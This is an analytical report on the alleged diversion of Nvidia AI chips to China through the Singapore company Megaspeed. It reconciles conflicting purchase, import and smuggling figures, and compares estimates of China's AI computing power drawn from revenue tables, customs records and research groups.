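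The change of owner mattered because BIS's October 2023 rule covered companies with an ultimate parent in China. A Singapore company with a Singapore owner could still buy controlled chips for data centres in Malaysia or Indonesia. The split from the games company took place earlier that year, before the rule.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified that Nvidia had vetted Megaspeed's engineering, financing, access to land and power, and customer commitments. Those commitments came from Alibaba, so Nvidia knew a Chinese company would be using the chips. That was lawful on the ordinary reading of the rules at the time, as long as the chips stayed outside China.

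| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Megaspeed agrees to rent computing power to a unit of Alibaba |
| June 2024 | Alibaba makes a payment under the agreement, and Megaspeed's subsidiaries begin importing Nvidia chips into Malaysia and Indonesia |
| During 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
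| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US and Singapore officials inspect the company and interview Alice Huang |
| 17 November 2026 | The US government confirms a criminal investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List |

By then Megaspeed had become Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia. Huang testified that he learned of the US investigation in 2024, which means Nvidia kept supplying Megaspeed, directly or through others, for at least five months after its chief executive knew about it. The investigation alone did not make those sales illegal.

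### What the published figures count

At least five dollar figures for Megaspeed's business are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $4.6 billion, about 136,000 chips | Imports found in customs records | From June 2024 |
| Nearly $12 billion | Nvidia chips that Megaspeed acquired | March 2024 to June 2025 |
| $13.3 billion | Internal contract approvals, including deposits, leases and loans | 2024 and 2025 |
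| $7.5 billion, about 240,000 chips | Chips that allegedly went to China, or computing power that Chinese companies used | About three years |
| $787 million | Imports after Nvidia's cut-off | From mid-2025 |

The $12 billion figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, and Senators Wyden and Warren repeated it in the letter that the Senate Finance Committee published. It is 2.6 times the customs figure. Timing could explain part of the gap, because a company orders chips months before it imports them. The customs figure also leaves out equipment that another party, such as a data-centre operator, imported on Megaspeed's behalf. But these effects would have to be very large to explain the $7.4 billion difference.

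Megaspeed's own records fit the customs figure better. Reuters reviewed 110 internal approvals worth $13.3 billion, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest. Many of them are not purchases of hardware from suppliers:

- Deposits, rental agreements and other entries involving Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore unit, add up to about $5.7 billion.
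- Deals for space in Malaysian data centres add up to $1.9 billion.
- Agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries add up to about $0.3 billion.

Subtracting these leaves at most $5.4 billion for everything Megaspeed agreed to buy from suppliers over the two years. That would cover $4.6 billion of imports but is less than half of $12 billion. If the senators' figure is right, the approvals must leave out more than half of Megaspeed's purchases. That is possible, since nobody has shown that the 110 approvals are complete.

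The approvals also seem to include some equipment twice. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 2,248 servers with H200s for $547 million, and a $445 million agreement with Apex covers 2,248 "computing modules". Because the quantities match, Megaspeed seems to have bought one batch of servers and rented it to Alibaba's unit. The $13.3 billion includes both contracts.

So neither sum can be used to measure sales. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* that Reuters could not establish which deals went through.

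The $7.5 billion figure is the hardest to interpret because press reports differ on what it covers. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* describes it as the value of imports, and reports that 240,000 banned chips, mostly H100s and H200s, moved into China. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) reports that a network around Alice Huang supplied Chinese companies with chips "or access to their computing power", and that how much hardware physically reached China is unknown.

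This difference is large because "supplying access", the looser description, could mean renting out chips in Malaysia. Lawful offshore use could then make up most of the $7.5 billion.

The dollar and chip figures are consistent with each other. At $7.5 billion for 240,000 chips, each chip would cost about $31,000. Speedmatrix agreed to pay about $244,000 for each H100 or H200 server, or $30,500 per chip if every server held eight. Someone probably derived one figure from the other using realistic prices, or took both from the same purchase records, but the match doesn't show where the chips went.

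The published evidence does not reconcile Megaspeed's nearly $12 billion of purchases, its $4.6 billion of recorded imports and the $7.5 billion worth of goods that allegedly went to China. Subtracting the recorded imports from the purchases leaves about $7.4 billion, but the near-match with the $7.5 billion looks like a coincidence. If the $7.5 billion is itself a count of imports, it cannot also be the part that was never imported. The 240,000 chips that allegedly went to China also outnumber Megaspeed's recorded imports by about 104,000. For both counts to be right, many of the chips must have come in through other companies or were missed by the customs search.

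### Searching for Megaspeed in Nvidia's revenue tables

If Nvidia had sold directly to Megaspeed, the sales would have appeared in the headquarters table under "Other", which covers customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China. Nvidia is very unlikely to have classed Megaspeed as Chinese, because the licence requirement would have applied to a company headquartered in China.

The "Other" line came to $4.4 billion in fiscal 2025, which ran from late January 2024 to late January 2025. If Megaspeed spread its $12 billion of purchases evenly over the 16 months, it bought about $8.3 billion of chips in that year, nearly twice the "Other" total.

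Megaspeed may have bought more towards the end of the period, so it is safer to compare over a longer one. Nvidia's "Other" revenue was about $1.0 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and $0.9 billion in the quarter to July. Adding these to the annual figure gives $6.3 billion over 18 months, which include all 16 months of Megaspeed's reported purchases. At least $5.7 billion of the $12 billion therefore went through customers that Nvidia counted under another country.

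That calculation assumes that Nvidia received the full $12 billion. If the figure is the price of finished servers, part of the money went to the server makers and their other suppliers. Accelerators made up about two-thirds of the price of the Shanghai hospital's server, which was a cheap one. Even at that share, Nvidia would have received $7.9 billion, still more than the line could include. The line could include all of Megaspeed's purchases only if Nvidia received less than 53% of the money and had almost no other direct customers in Europe, Japan, South Korea, India or the Gulf.

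The result depends on which published figure is right. If Megaspeed bought only the $4.6 billion of hardware in the customs records, its purchases would fit under "Other" and leave $1.7 billion for everyone else. This is hard to believe but arithmetically possible, since many companies in those countries also buy through server makers.

The months after June 2025 provide a check that does not depend on Megaspeed's total. If Megaspeed had been a large direct customer, the "Other" line should have fallen once Nvidia stopped selling to it. Instead, the line rose to $1.1 billion in the October quarter and about $1.3 billion in the January quarter. New customers could have made up for lost sales, but the simpler explanation is that Megaspeed had contributed little to "Other".

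Megaspeed reportedly bought largely through server makers, and its internal records list orders with one of them, Inspur's Californian affiliate Aivres. The largest of these orders add up to $2.5 billion and include about 6,500 servers with H100s and H200s. An order dated July 2025 and its additional components account for $940 million of that, which leaves $1.6 billion that could fall within the senators' 16 months. That is only 13% of $12 billion, so if the larger total is right, Megaspeed must have had other big suppliers.

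How Nvidia would have recorded the chips depends on the route:

| Nvidia's direct customer | Line under billing location | Line under headquarters location |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed, invoiced in Singapore | Singapore | Other |
| Aivres, invoiced in California | United States | United States, or China if Nvidia goes by the parent |
| Aivres, invoiced in Singapore | Singapore | United States, or China if Nvidia goes by the parent |
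| A Taiwanese server maker, invoiced at home | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| A Taiwanese server maker, invoiced in Singapore | Singapore | Taiwan |

None of these routes puts a dollar on a line for Malaysia or Indonesia, where Megaspeed's subsidiaries imported the chips.

Nvidia's old billing table shows about $42.9 billion billed to Singapore in the 18 months to July 2025. That total is large enough to include all $12 billion of Megaspeed's purchases, which would have made up 28% of it. People who suspected in early 2025 that a buyer with Chinese ties was behind some of the Singapore invoices could have been right, but they couldn't have confirmed it from the size of the total.

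Nvidia's 99% statement implies that customers based outside the United States accounted for at most $190 million of the controlled products on the Singapore line in the two quarters to July 2025. At its average rate, Megaspeed would have bought about $3.8 billion of chips between February and June 2025. If the 99% figure refers to Nvidia's direct customers, no more than about 5% of those purchases could have been direct sales to Megaspeed on Singapore invoices.

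But if Aivres counts as a US-based customer, Nvidia could have billed chips for Megaspeed to Singapore and included them in the 99%. The senators' suspicion that Nvidia dropped the Singapore line to hide Megaspeed also depends on such invoices, because direct sales to Megaspeed could have been at most a small part of the line by then.

If Nvidia had counted Aivres as Chinese, the chips would have raised the China line in the headquarters table. A reader could have mistaken that increase for sales to China, when the servers were for Malaysia. The increase would have reflected the server maker's Chinese parent, not where the chips ran.

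The rule on disclosing large customers would not have revealed Megaspeed either. Average purchases of $8.3 billion in fiscal 2025 would have been about 6% of Nvidia's revenue, well below the 10% threshold. Nvidia also applied the test to whichever firm it invoiced, so the purchases would have counted toward Aivres's total rather than Megaspeed's.

### The cut-off that Nvidia's customers didn't feel

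Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Nvidia can refuse to invoice Megaspeed, but a server maker that already has the chips may still deliver them. Speedmatrix's $804 million order with Aivres for 249 computing modules with GB300s, one of the Blackwell chips, is dated July 2025.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). The New York Times put the shipments at more than $800 million within about eight months, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (2026). The three amounts are so close that they may all refer to the Aivres order, though Reuters could not confirm that Aivres delivered it.

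Such deliveries would not have broken US law merely because Nvidia had blocked the buyer, because the list was Nvidia's own and BIS did not restrict Megaspeed until November 2026. Nvidia's revenue table would not have shown them. If Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, it booked the revenue when the chips went to Aivres, perhaps before the cut-off.

### Could Alibaba's accounts have helped?

Two entries from March 2025 record Apex's refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Together, the deposits equal about a fifth of Alibaba's planned average annual spending on cloud and AI infrastructure.

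Both deposits equal about $3.45 million per system. Megaspeed agreed to pay Aivres about $3.2 million for each GB300 module, before additional components. Alibaba's unit therefore seems to have deposited roughly the full price of the hardware. Financially, this looks close to buying the systems and keeping them in someone else's data centre, but Megaspeed would still own them, and Alibaba would record a deposit instead of servers.

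The deposit should appear somewhere among Alibaba's assets, but a reader of the group's accounts would be unlikely to recognise it, because a total for deposits and prepayments doesn't show who holds the money or what it secures. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) notes that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity in South-east Asia, so even a reader who correctly guessed that Alibaba was paying for chips abroad could not have identified Megaspeed from that alone.

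### The records that raised the alarm

Commerce began its investigation in 2024, after "proactive monitoring" for diversion turned up suspicious activity, the Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with Commerce. Nvidia did not publish its accounts for fiscal 2025, the year Megaspeed's imports started, until February 2025. The joint statement doesn't specify what officials were monitoring, but they can see shipment filings that the public can't. Officials asked Nvidia for its sales, including indirect ones, which its revenue table does not identify.

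Customs data gave outsiders most of the information missing from the revenue tables. An import record can name the company receiving the goods, the country they enter, and their value, and it can be available long before an annual report. Journalists could therefore add up Megaspeed's imports without knowing whom Nvidia had invoiced. But each record covers only one border crossing, so even a correct Malaysian import record would not show whether someone later moved the servers to China under false labels.

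Customs data also has to be searched under more than one company name. A search for "Megaspeed" would miss anything that Speedmatrix imported. The companies that BIS blacklisted in November include others with unrelated names, such as MSFusion and Swiftdata, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Company registries show how these names are connected, so they need to be checked first.

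Corporate registries also list owners. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used these records to connect Megaspeed, through a network of companies, to past Chinese state investment. This link is relevant to whether Megaspeed's suppliers needed licences under the 2023 rule. But a past investor is not necessarily the parent today, and Megaspeed had a Singapore owner on paper before it imported anything. The records gave officials a reason to ask who controlled the company but did not establish who did.

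Inspections of Megaspeed's sites reportedly found fewer chips than it had imported. Of all the warning signs, this bears most directly on whether chips went to China, because it compares what entered a country with what is still there. It is still far from proof, because some chips could have been in a warehouse waiting for power, in a data centre that the inspectors did not visit, or with a lawful buyer elsewhere in the region. A matching count would not have cleared Megaspeed either, because some of the boxes could have been dummies like those in the alleged Supermicro scheme.

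Electricity provides a rough check on the warehouse explanation. At 10 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, 136,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts before cooling, and more if many were Blackwells. Megaspeed's largest listed data-centre agreement, signed with YTL in Malaysia in May 2025, was for 96 megawatts. A proposed agreement for another 100 megawatts was not due to provide any capacity until 2026. Megaspeed also had smaller leases in Malaysia and projects in Indonesia and Thailand, so the shortfall may be smaller than these two agreements suggest. Still, some chips could plausibly have arrived before Megaspeed had enough power to run them.

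The most direct evidence comes from Shanghai. In 2024 Megaspeed circulated an investor presentation that showed its largest data centre in an unnamed "specific area". The picture was a rendering of a Shanghai project linked to Alice Huang. The picture alone is weak evidence, because a designer could have chosen it carelessly. Bloomberg later reported that filings with Chinese regulators showed Nvidia chips at the site, and that Chinese companies linked to Huang and Megaspeed had installed them after smugglers brought them in.

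A filing of this kind places hardware at a particular address in China, which nothing in Nvidia's accounts does, but it does not show how the hardware got there. To prove that Megaspeed supplied the chips in Shanghai, investigators would need to match them to its imports, for instance by serial number, because they could have come from a different smuggler.

The amounts in Chinese records are also small compared with the allegation. The nearly 400 servers that the New York Times traced to three companies with ties to Huang would have cost about $98 million at the prices Speedmatrix paid, or 1.3% of $7.5 billion. The records probably capture only part of the total, because companies that install smuggled chips don't want to advertise them, but nothing in the records supports a figure in the billions.

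### The replies, and the case so far

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the company says no verifiable evidence supports the claims against it. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed announced an internal investigation on 12 November 2026. The company also said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

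A census could resolve the gap between the imports and the inspections if it listed serial numbers and locations and BIS could check them. That check matters partly because Megaspeed is paying the firm that will do the counting. A total alone would be of little use, because the published import figures already disagree by billions of dollars.

Nvidia's public position has shifted from defending its checks to distancing itself from Megaspeed. Asked about Megaspeed in October 2025, Nvidia said its field operations, finance and compliance teams evaluated and cleared all cloud partners before they could receive products. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list four months earlier. For more than a year, Nvidia declined to answer questions about the Shanghai data centre. An Nvidia lawyer later told a White House official that the company had cut Megaspeed off, and that Alice Huang was "not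 as important" there as she had claimed.

By December 2026 Nvidia was saying its policy was to comply with export controls and that it was cooperating with congressional investigations. It was also completing due diligence on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it, which suggests that it now sees the indirect route as a problem. Jensen Huang told the Senate he wanted "to get to the bottom" of the reports.

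Alibaba disputes the blacklisting of Apex and says Apex never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions. The internal records Reuters reviewed are consistent with this, since they don't show any hardware reaching China, but they don't identify who used the computing power.

Singapore has not published a conclusion. Its officials joined the inspection in June 2025. According to the New York Times, a US official and Singapore police then asked Alice Huang whether technology declared for Malaysia had gone to China. The police were dissatisfied with her answers and took her passport. On 24 November 2026 the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the investigation was continuing and that Singapore did not want companies to use the country as a "conduit" around American export controls.

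BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. It did not state that any of them had diverted a chip. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that BIS is likely to refuse licences to supply them. BIS can list a company without giving it a hearing first, and a listing requires much less evidence than a conviction.

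The Justice Department has led the criminal investigation since the inspection of June 2025. In its November statement, the department counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations but announced no charges against Megaspeed. The Business Times reported on 5 December 2026 that none of the governments investigating the company had charged it.

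## From dollars to a number of chips

Some records of Megaspeed's business are in dollars and others are in chips. To compare them, or to turn a line in any company's accounts into computing power, analysts use a short calculation:

chips = revenue in the line × share spent on accelerators × share reaching the place in question ÷ average price per chip

Multiplying the number of chips of each model by that model's performance relative to an H100 gives H100-equivalents, so old and new chips can be added together.

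The method works well for Nvidia's worldwide sales. Epoch AI used Nvidia's revenue, its comments on which products were selling, and reported prices to estimate shipments up to October 2025, excluding chips made for China. Its estimates were 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwells. Jensen Huang's totals were 4 million and 3 million, so the estimates were about 8% too high and 15% too low. The calculation is much less reliable for a single country, because revenue is the only one of these inputs that Nvidia publishes by country.

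### Where the inputs come from

That input is revenue, which Nvidia reports to the nearest million dollars, although what each line covers depends on its method of sorting sales.

Nvidia gives only worldwide figures for the share of spending that goes to accelerators. In fiscal 2025 its data-centre revenue was $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion was for compute and the rest for networking. Compute made up 78% of the company's total revenue. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of compute revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services, so the correction for software and cloud services is small. But customers in one country may buy a very different mix from customers worldwide.

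No company reports what share of its chips reaches a particular place. An analyst who only wants to count purchases can set this share to 100%, but counting the chips in China requires estimating it from evidence outside the accounts.

Prices are better known, although most accelerators have no list price. Huang said 4 million Hopper-generation chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which would mean an average closer to $30,000. The table combines Epoch AI's price ranges with performance ratios implied by the chip counts in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The last column uses the midpoint of each price range.

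| Chip | Price | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.32 | 26 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.15 | 12 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | 1 | 35 |
| B200 in a GB200 system | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 | 67 |

A million dollars therefore buys more than five times as much computing power when spent on Blackwells as on H20s. If a line covers several models, calculating each one separately is best, because price and performance change together.

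The price also has to match the seller. An H100 server costs about 38% more than the eight accelerators inside it, according to one estimate that Epoch AI cites. At a chip price of $25,000, the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers in the 2026 indictment would equal 100,000 chips, but at a server price of $34,500 per chip, they would equal only about 72,000. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the original price, so applying Nvidia's prices to a smuggler's sales would overstate the number of chips even more.

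The performance ratio depends on what the buyer uses the chips for. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both compare peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and ignore memory, where the H20 is strong. IFP's *The H20 Problem* puts the H20 20% ahead of the H100 for inference (running a trained model). So 100,000 H20s count as 15,000 H100-equivalents on the usual measure, but could do the inference work of 120,000 H100s.

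### Converting the $7.9 billion

Nvidia's China revenue for fiscal 2025 was about $7.9 billion higher when counted by customers' headquarters than by billing location. If that entire difference had been spent on accelerators at $25,000 to $40,000 each, a common price range for H100s in early 2024, it would have bought about 200,000 to 320,000 of them.

H100s are a poor guess at what the customers bought, because companies headquartered in China needed a licence for them wherever Nvidia delivered the chips, while the H20 needed none that year. At $12,200 each, the middle of Epoch AI's range, $7.9 billion would have bought about 648,000 H20s. That is twice as many chips as the H100 estimate, but their combined computing power is lower, at 97,000 H100-equivalents.

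Some of the money must also have been spent on other products. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban in April 2025. Nvidia made $4.6 billion of those sales in the last quarter of that period, which falls in fiscal 2026. That leaves about $13.4 billion for fiscal 2025, or 54% of the $25.0 billion that Chinese-headquartered customers spent with Nvidia that year.

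| Assumption | Accelerator share | Price | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s only, low price | 100% | $25,000 | 316,000 | 316,000 |
| H100s only, high price | 100% | $40,000 | 198,000 | 198,000 |
| H100s, with Nvidia's worldwide product mix | 78% | $25,000 | 246,000 | 246,000 |
| H20s only | 100% | $12,200 | 648,000 | 97,000 |
| H20s, with their estimated share of the China line | 54% | $12,200 | 350,000 | 52,000 |
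| H20s, mostly other products | 25% | $12,200 | 162,000 | 24,000 |

The fifth row is the most realistic, but its 54% could be too low or too high. Chinese companies may have been more likely to use foreign invoicing for accelerators than for gaming cards, which would make the true share higher. Some H20s probably reached China through Taiwanese server makers, whose purchases Nvidia counts under Taiwan, and that would make the true share lower.

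The estimate depends most on the accelerator share. Lowering that share from 100% to 25% cuts the result by a factor of four. Assuming H20s instead of H100s at $25,000 cuts the computing power by a factor of 3.3, and going from one end of a price range to the other changes the result by a factor of about 1.5. Networking matters even less, because it was only 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A breakdown of the China line by product would therefore remove most of the uncertainty, while better price data would improve the estimate only a little.

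All of these figures count purchases, and the buyers could have installed or resold the chips outside China. To estimate how many chips reached China, one would have to multiply by the share that went there, which Nvidia does not publish and may not know.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Estimates of diversion mostly start from evidence about smugglers, because a diverted chip looks like an ordinary sale in Nvidia's accounts.

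In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk and sending on part of what they receive. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results.

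The inputs came mainly from press investigations, which included interviews with smugglers and reports of individual orders, one of them for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If the other listings had as many, the total was about 98,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings were probably fake and that the largest deals would not have been advertised there.

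Financial disclosures play little part in the CNAS estimate, which comes from a simulation based on sellers and order sizes. Grunewald and Fist cite Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's revenue as a supporting sign of diversion, but this argument has two weaknesses. They describe the share as exports to Singapore, when it measures sales invoiced there, and they describe a sharp increase shortly after the October 2023 ban, although Singapore revenue fell in the first quarter after it.

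Epoch AI used two approaches to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first starts with alleged diversions in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nine-tenths of the computing power. For Supermicro, Epoch AI converts $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. For Megaspeed, it subtracts the 86,000 chips that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites from the 136,000 imported. Epoch AI then lowers the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and raises it for undetected smuggling.

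The correction for undetected smuggling is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about 25% of diversion has been detected, a figure it chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really arrived, the total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, about 160,000 at 80%, and 1.3 million at 10%.

The second approach multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first approach.

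Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the first. This narrowed the range, but the two approaches share some evidence, including several cases. If journalists exaggerated those cases, both results would be too high, and averaging would not correct the error.

ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its estimate for 2025 alone had been 240,000 before news of the Supermicro indictment raised it by 30%, to 312,000.

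The *Financial Times* figure is narrower, covering more than $1 billion of chips sold in China in about three months after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. The report, reposted as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, draws on sales contracts and interviews with people in the trade. It also describes open advertising on Chinese social media and pictures of servers with Supermicro, Dell and Asus logos. The newspaper did not suggest that these companies knew about the sales, and all three said they complied with export controls. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, assuming 55% were B200s. That is almost $42,000 a chip, including the smugglers' markup.

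### Estimates of what Chinese companies own

Financial disclosures are much more useful for estimating lawful sales. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers have officially bought Nvidia chips equal to about 400,000 H100s since 2022. It based this estimate on Nvidia's statements about its China revenue, reported revenue from the A800, H800 and H20, and reported prices. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That share includes chips from AMD and Huawei but excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

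ChinaTalk added up every source it could identify and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips used remotely outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

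ChinaTalk's high estimate of legal purchases is only 1.4 times its low estimate, while its high estimate of smuggled chips is about seven times the low one. The legal range is narrower because ChinaTalk could work out most of those purchases from the filings of listed sellers, but had to estimate smuggling with a simulation.

The largest item, remote use, explains most of the apparent conflict with Epoch AI's 5%. For example, ChinaTalk includes a cluster that Oracle runs in Malaysia for ByteDance, while Epoch AI counts Oracle's chips as American-owned. Both figures can be right, but adding remote use to a worldwide table of chip owners would count those chips twice.

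Some published totals presumably include many cards much cheaper than the H20. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* cites a figure from IDC, a market-research firm, of 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China. That many H20s would have cost about $27 billion, more than Chinese-headquartered customers spent on all Nvidia products in either fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026.

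Another method is to count known installations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that China had 15% of the computing power in its database. But the database covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, based on a comparison with total chip production. If Chinese owners are more secretive than American ones, China's true share is higher. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of verified Chinese systems as lower bounds for this reason.

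### Counting each chip once

A single smuggled accelerator can appear in Nvidia's revenue, a server maker's revenue, Malaysian import records, an indictment and a Chinese reseller's advertisement, so adding these sources together would count it five times.

The usual way to avoid counting the same chips twice is to count them at one point in the chain and use the other sources as checks. Epoch AI, for example, averages its two smuggling estimates instead of adding them, because one counts chips as they leave the lawful supply chain and the other counts them as sellers pass them on in China.

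Two sources on chips reaching China in spring 2025 may count some of the same chips. The *Financial Times* reported sales equal to about 24,000 chips between April and July, and US prosecutors allege that $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China in April and May. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's Supermicro estimate, those servers contained about 16,000 chips. The combined total is therefore between about 24,000 chips, if the newspaper's figure includes all of the Supermicro chips, and about 40,000, if it includes none. Some overlap is likely because Supermicro's products featured heavily in the newspaper's report, but nobody has published serial numbers that would show how much.

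Timing can also cause double counting. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers chips to a server maker, but the finished server may not start running until months later. An analyst who uses Nvidia's sales for 2025 and import records for 2026 could count the same chip in both years.

Nvidia's total production limits any worldwide estimate. Epoch AI estimates chip ownership by dividing all the accelerators Nvidia has sold among their owners, so any chip it assigns to a Chinese buyer reduces another owner's share. The five largest American cloud and internet companies own about 60% of the computing power Nvidia has sold. About a quarter belongs to buyers for whom Epoch AI has no full breakdown, which is roughly 4 to 5 million H100-equivalents on its figures.

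Most smuggled chips probably came from this last group, since known cases involve server makers and small Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 would be about 15% of the group's total, and 1.6 million would be over a third. A figure of 5 million is close to impossible, because it would leave no chips for the many smaller cloud companies in Europe, Asia and the Gulf. The limit assumes that Nvidia correctly identified what its biggest customers bought, and that those customers did not resell large numbers of chips.

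The fixed total is less helpful for smaller amounts. Moving 100,000 H100-equivalents from the unidentified buyers to China would change that group's total by only 2–3%, well within the error of the estimate.

### Trade statistics as a cross-check

Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Nvidia's "Other" line, which includes every customer headquartered in Malaysia, was about $1.0 billion for the whole quarter to April. The surge in the trade figures therefore did not appear in Nvidia's revenue table.

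They did not show its cause. Malaysia was building data centres, and buyers had reason to hurry before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance deadline in May. Some of the computers could also have been on their way to China.

Comparing Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade gives stronger evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia do. If the $3.2 billion difference was entirely AI servers at $35,000 to $45,000 per chip, it represents about 70,000 to 90,000 chips.

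The gap could have other causes. An exporter may have named Hong Kong as the destination, or the two customs services may have classified the same machines differently. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* also notes that customs categories do not separate accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. A high value per kilogram or per machine can suggest that a shipment contains AI servers, but national totals often lack that detail.

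Individual shipping records are more specific but incomplete. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, examined six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents and trade data explicitly mentioned. The group says its count almost certainly understates the true volume.

In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the world's AI computing power had gone since 2022. It put 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The figure for China offers a rough check on the smuggling estimates. Epoch AI's figure for Chinese ownership is a little over 1 million H100-equivalents, out of a world total of about 20 million. That leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers, which add about 200,000 according to ChinaTalk. Adding the median smuggling estimate brings China's share to about 9%, compared with about 10% in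 the estimate from customs records.

The match is encouraging but doesn't narrow the range much. China's share would be about 8% with the lowest smuggling estimate and about 14% with the highest. A customs figure of "about 10%" is consistent with most of the values in between, and it covers a later period.

### Are the ranges too wide for policy?

Epoch AI's high estimate of smuggling is more than five times its low one, and the two would call for different responses. If the low estimate is right, investigators or journalists have already found the cases that account for most smuggled chips. If the high estimate is right, China has obtained more computing power from smuggling than from lawful purchases, and most of the smuggling remains undetected. ChinaTalk concludes that without a firm number, people can judge whether the controls work only on "hunches".

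The ranges are also too wide to show whether enforcement is improving. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 66,000 and 440,000 chips into China in 2024 and between 110,000 and 751,000 in 2025, so smuggling could have doubled or halved between the two years.

Grunewald and Fist reply that their estimate is meant to help set priorities until better data exist, and that some decisions would be the same anywhere in the range. They calculate that smuggling 100,000 chips a year at a 30% markup would earn a gross profit of about $900 million, compared with the $55 million BIS had for export enforcement in 2024. At 10,000 chips, the bottom of their range, the profit would still be about $90 million, so the argument that smugglers can outspend the agency holds across the range.

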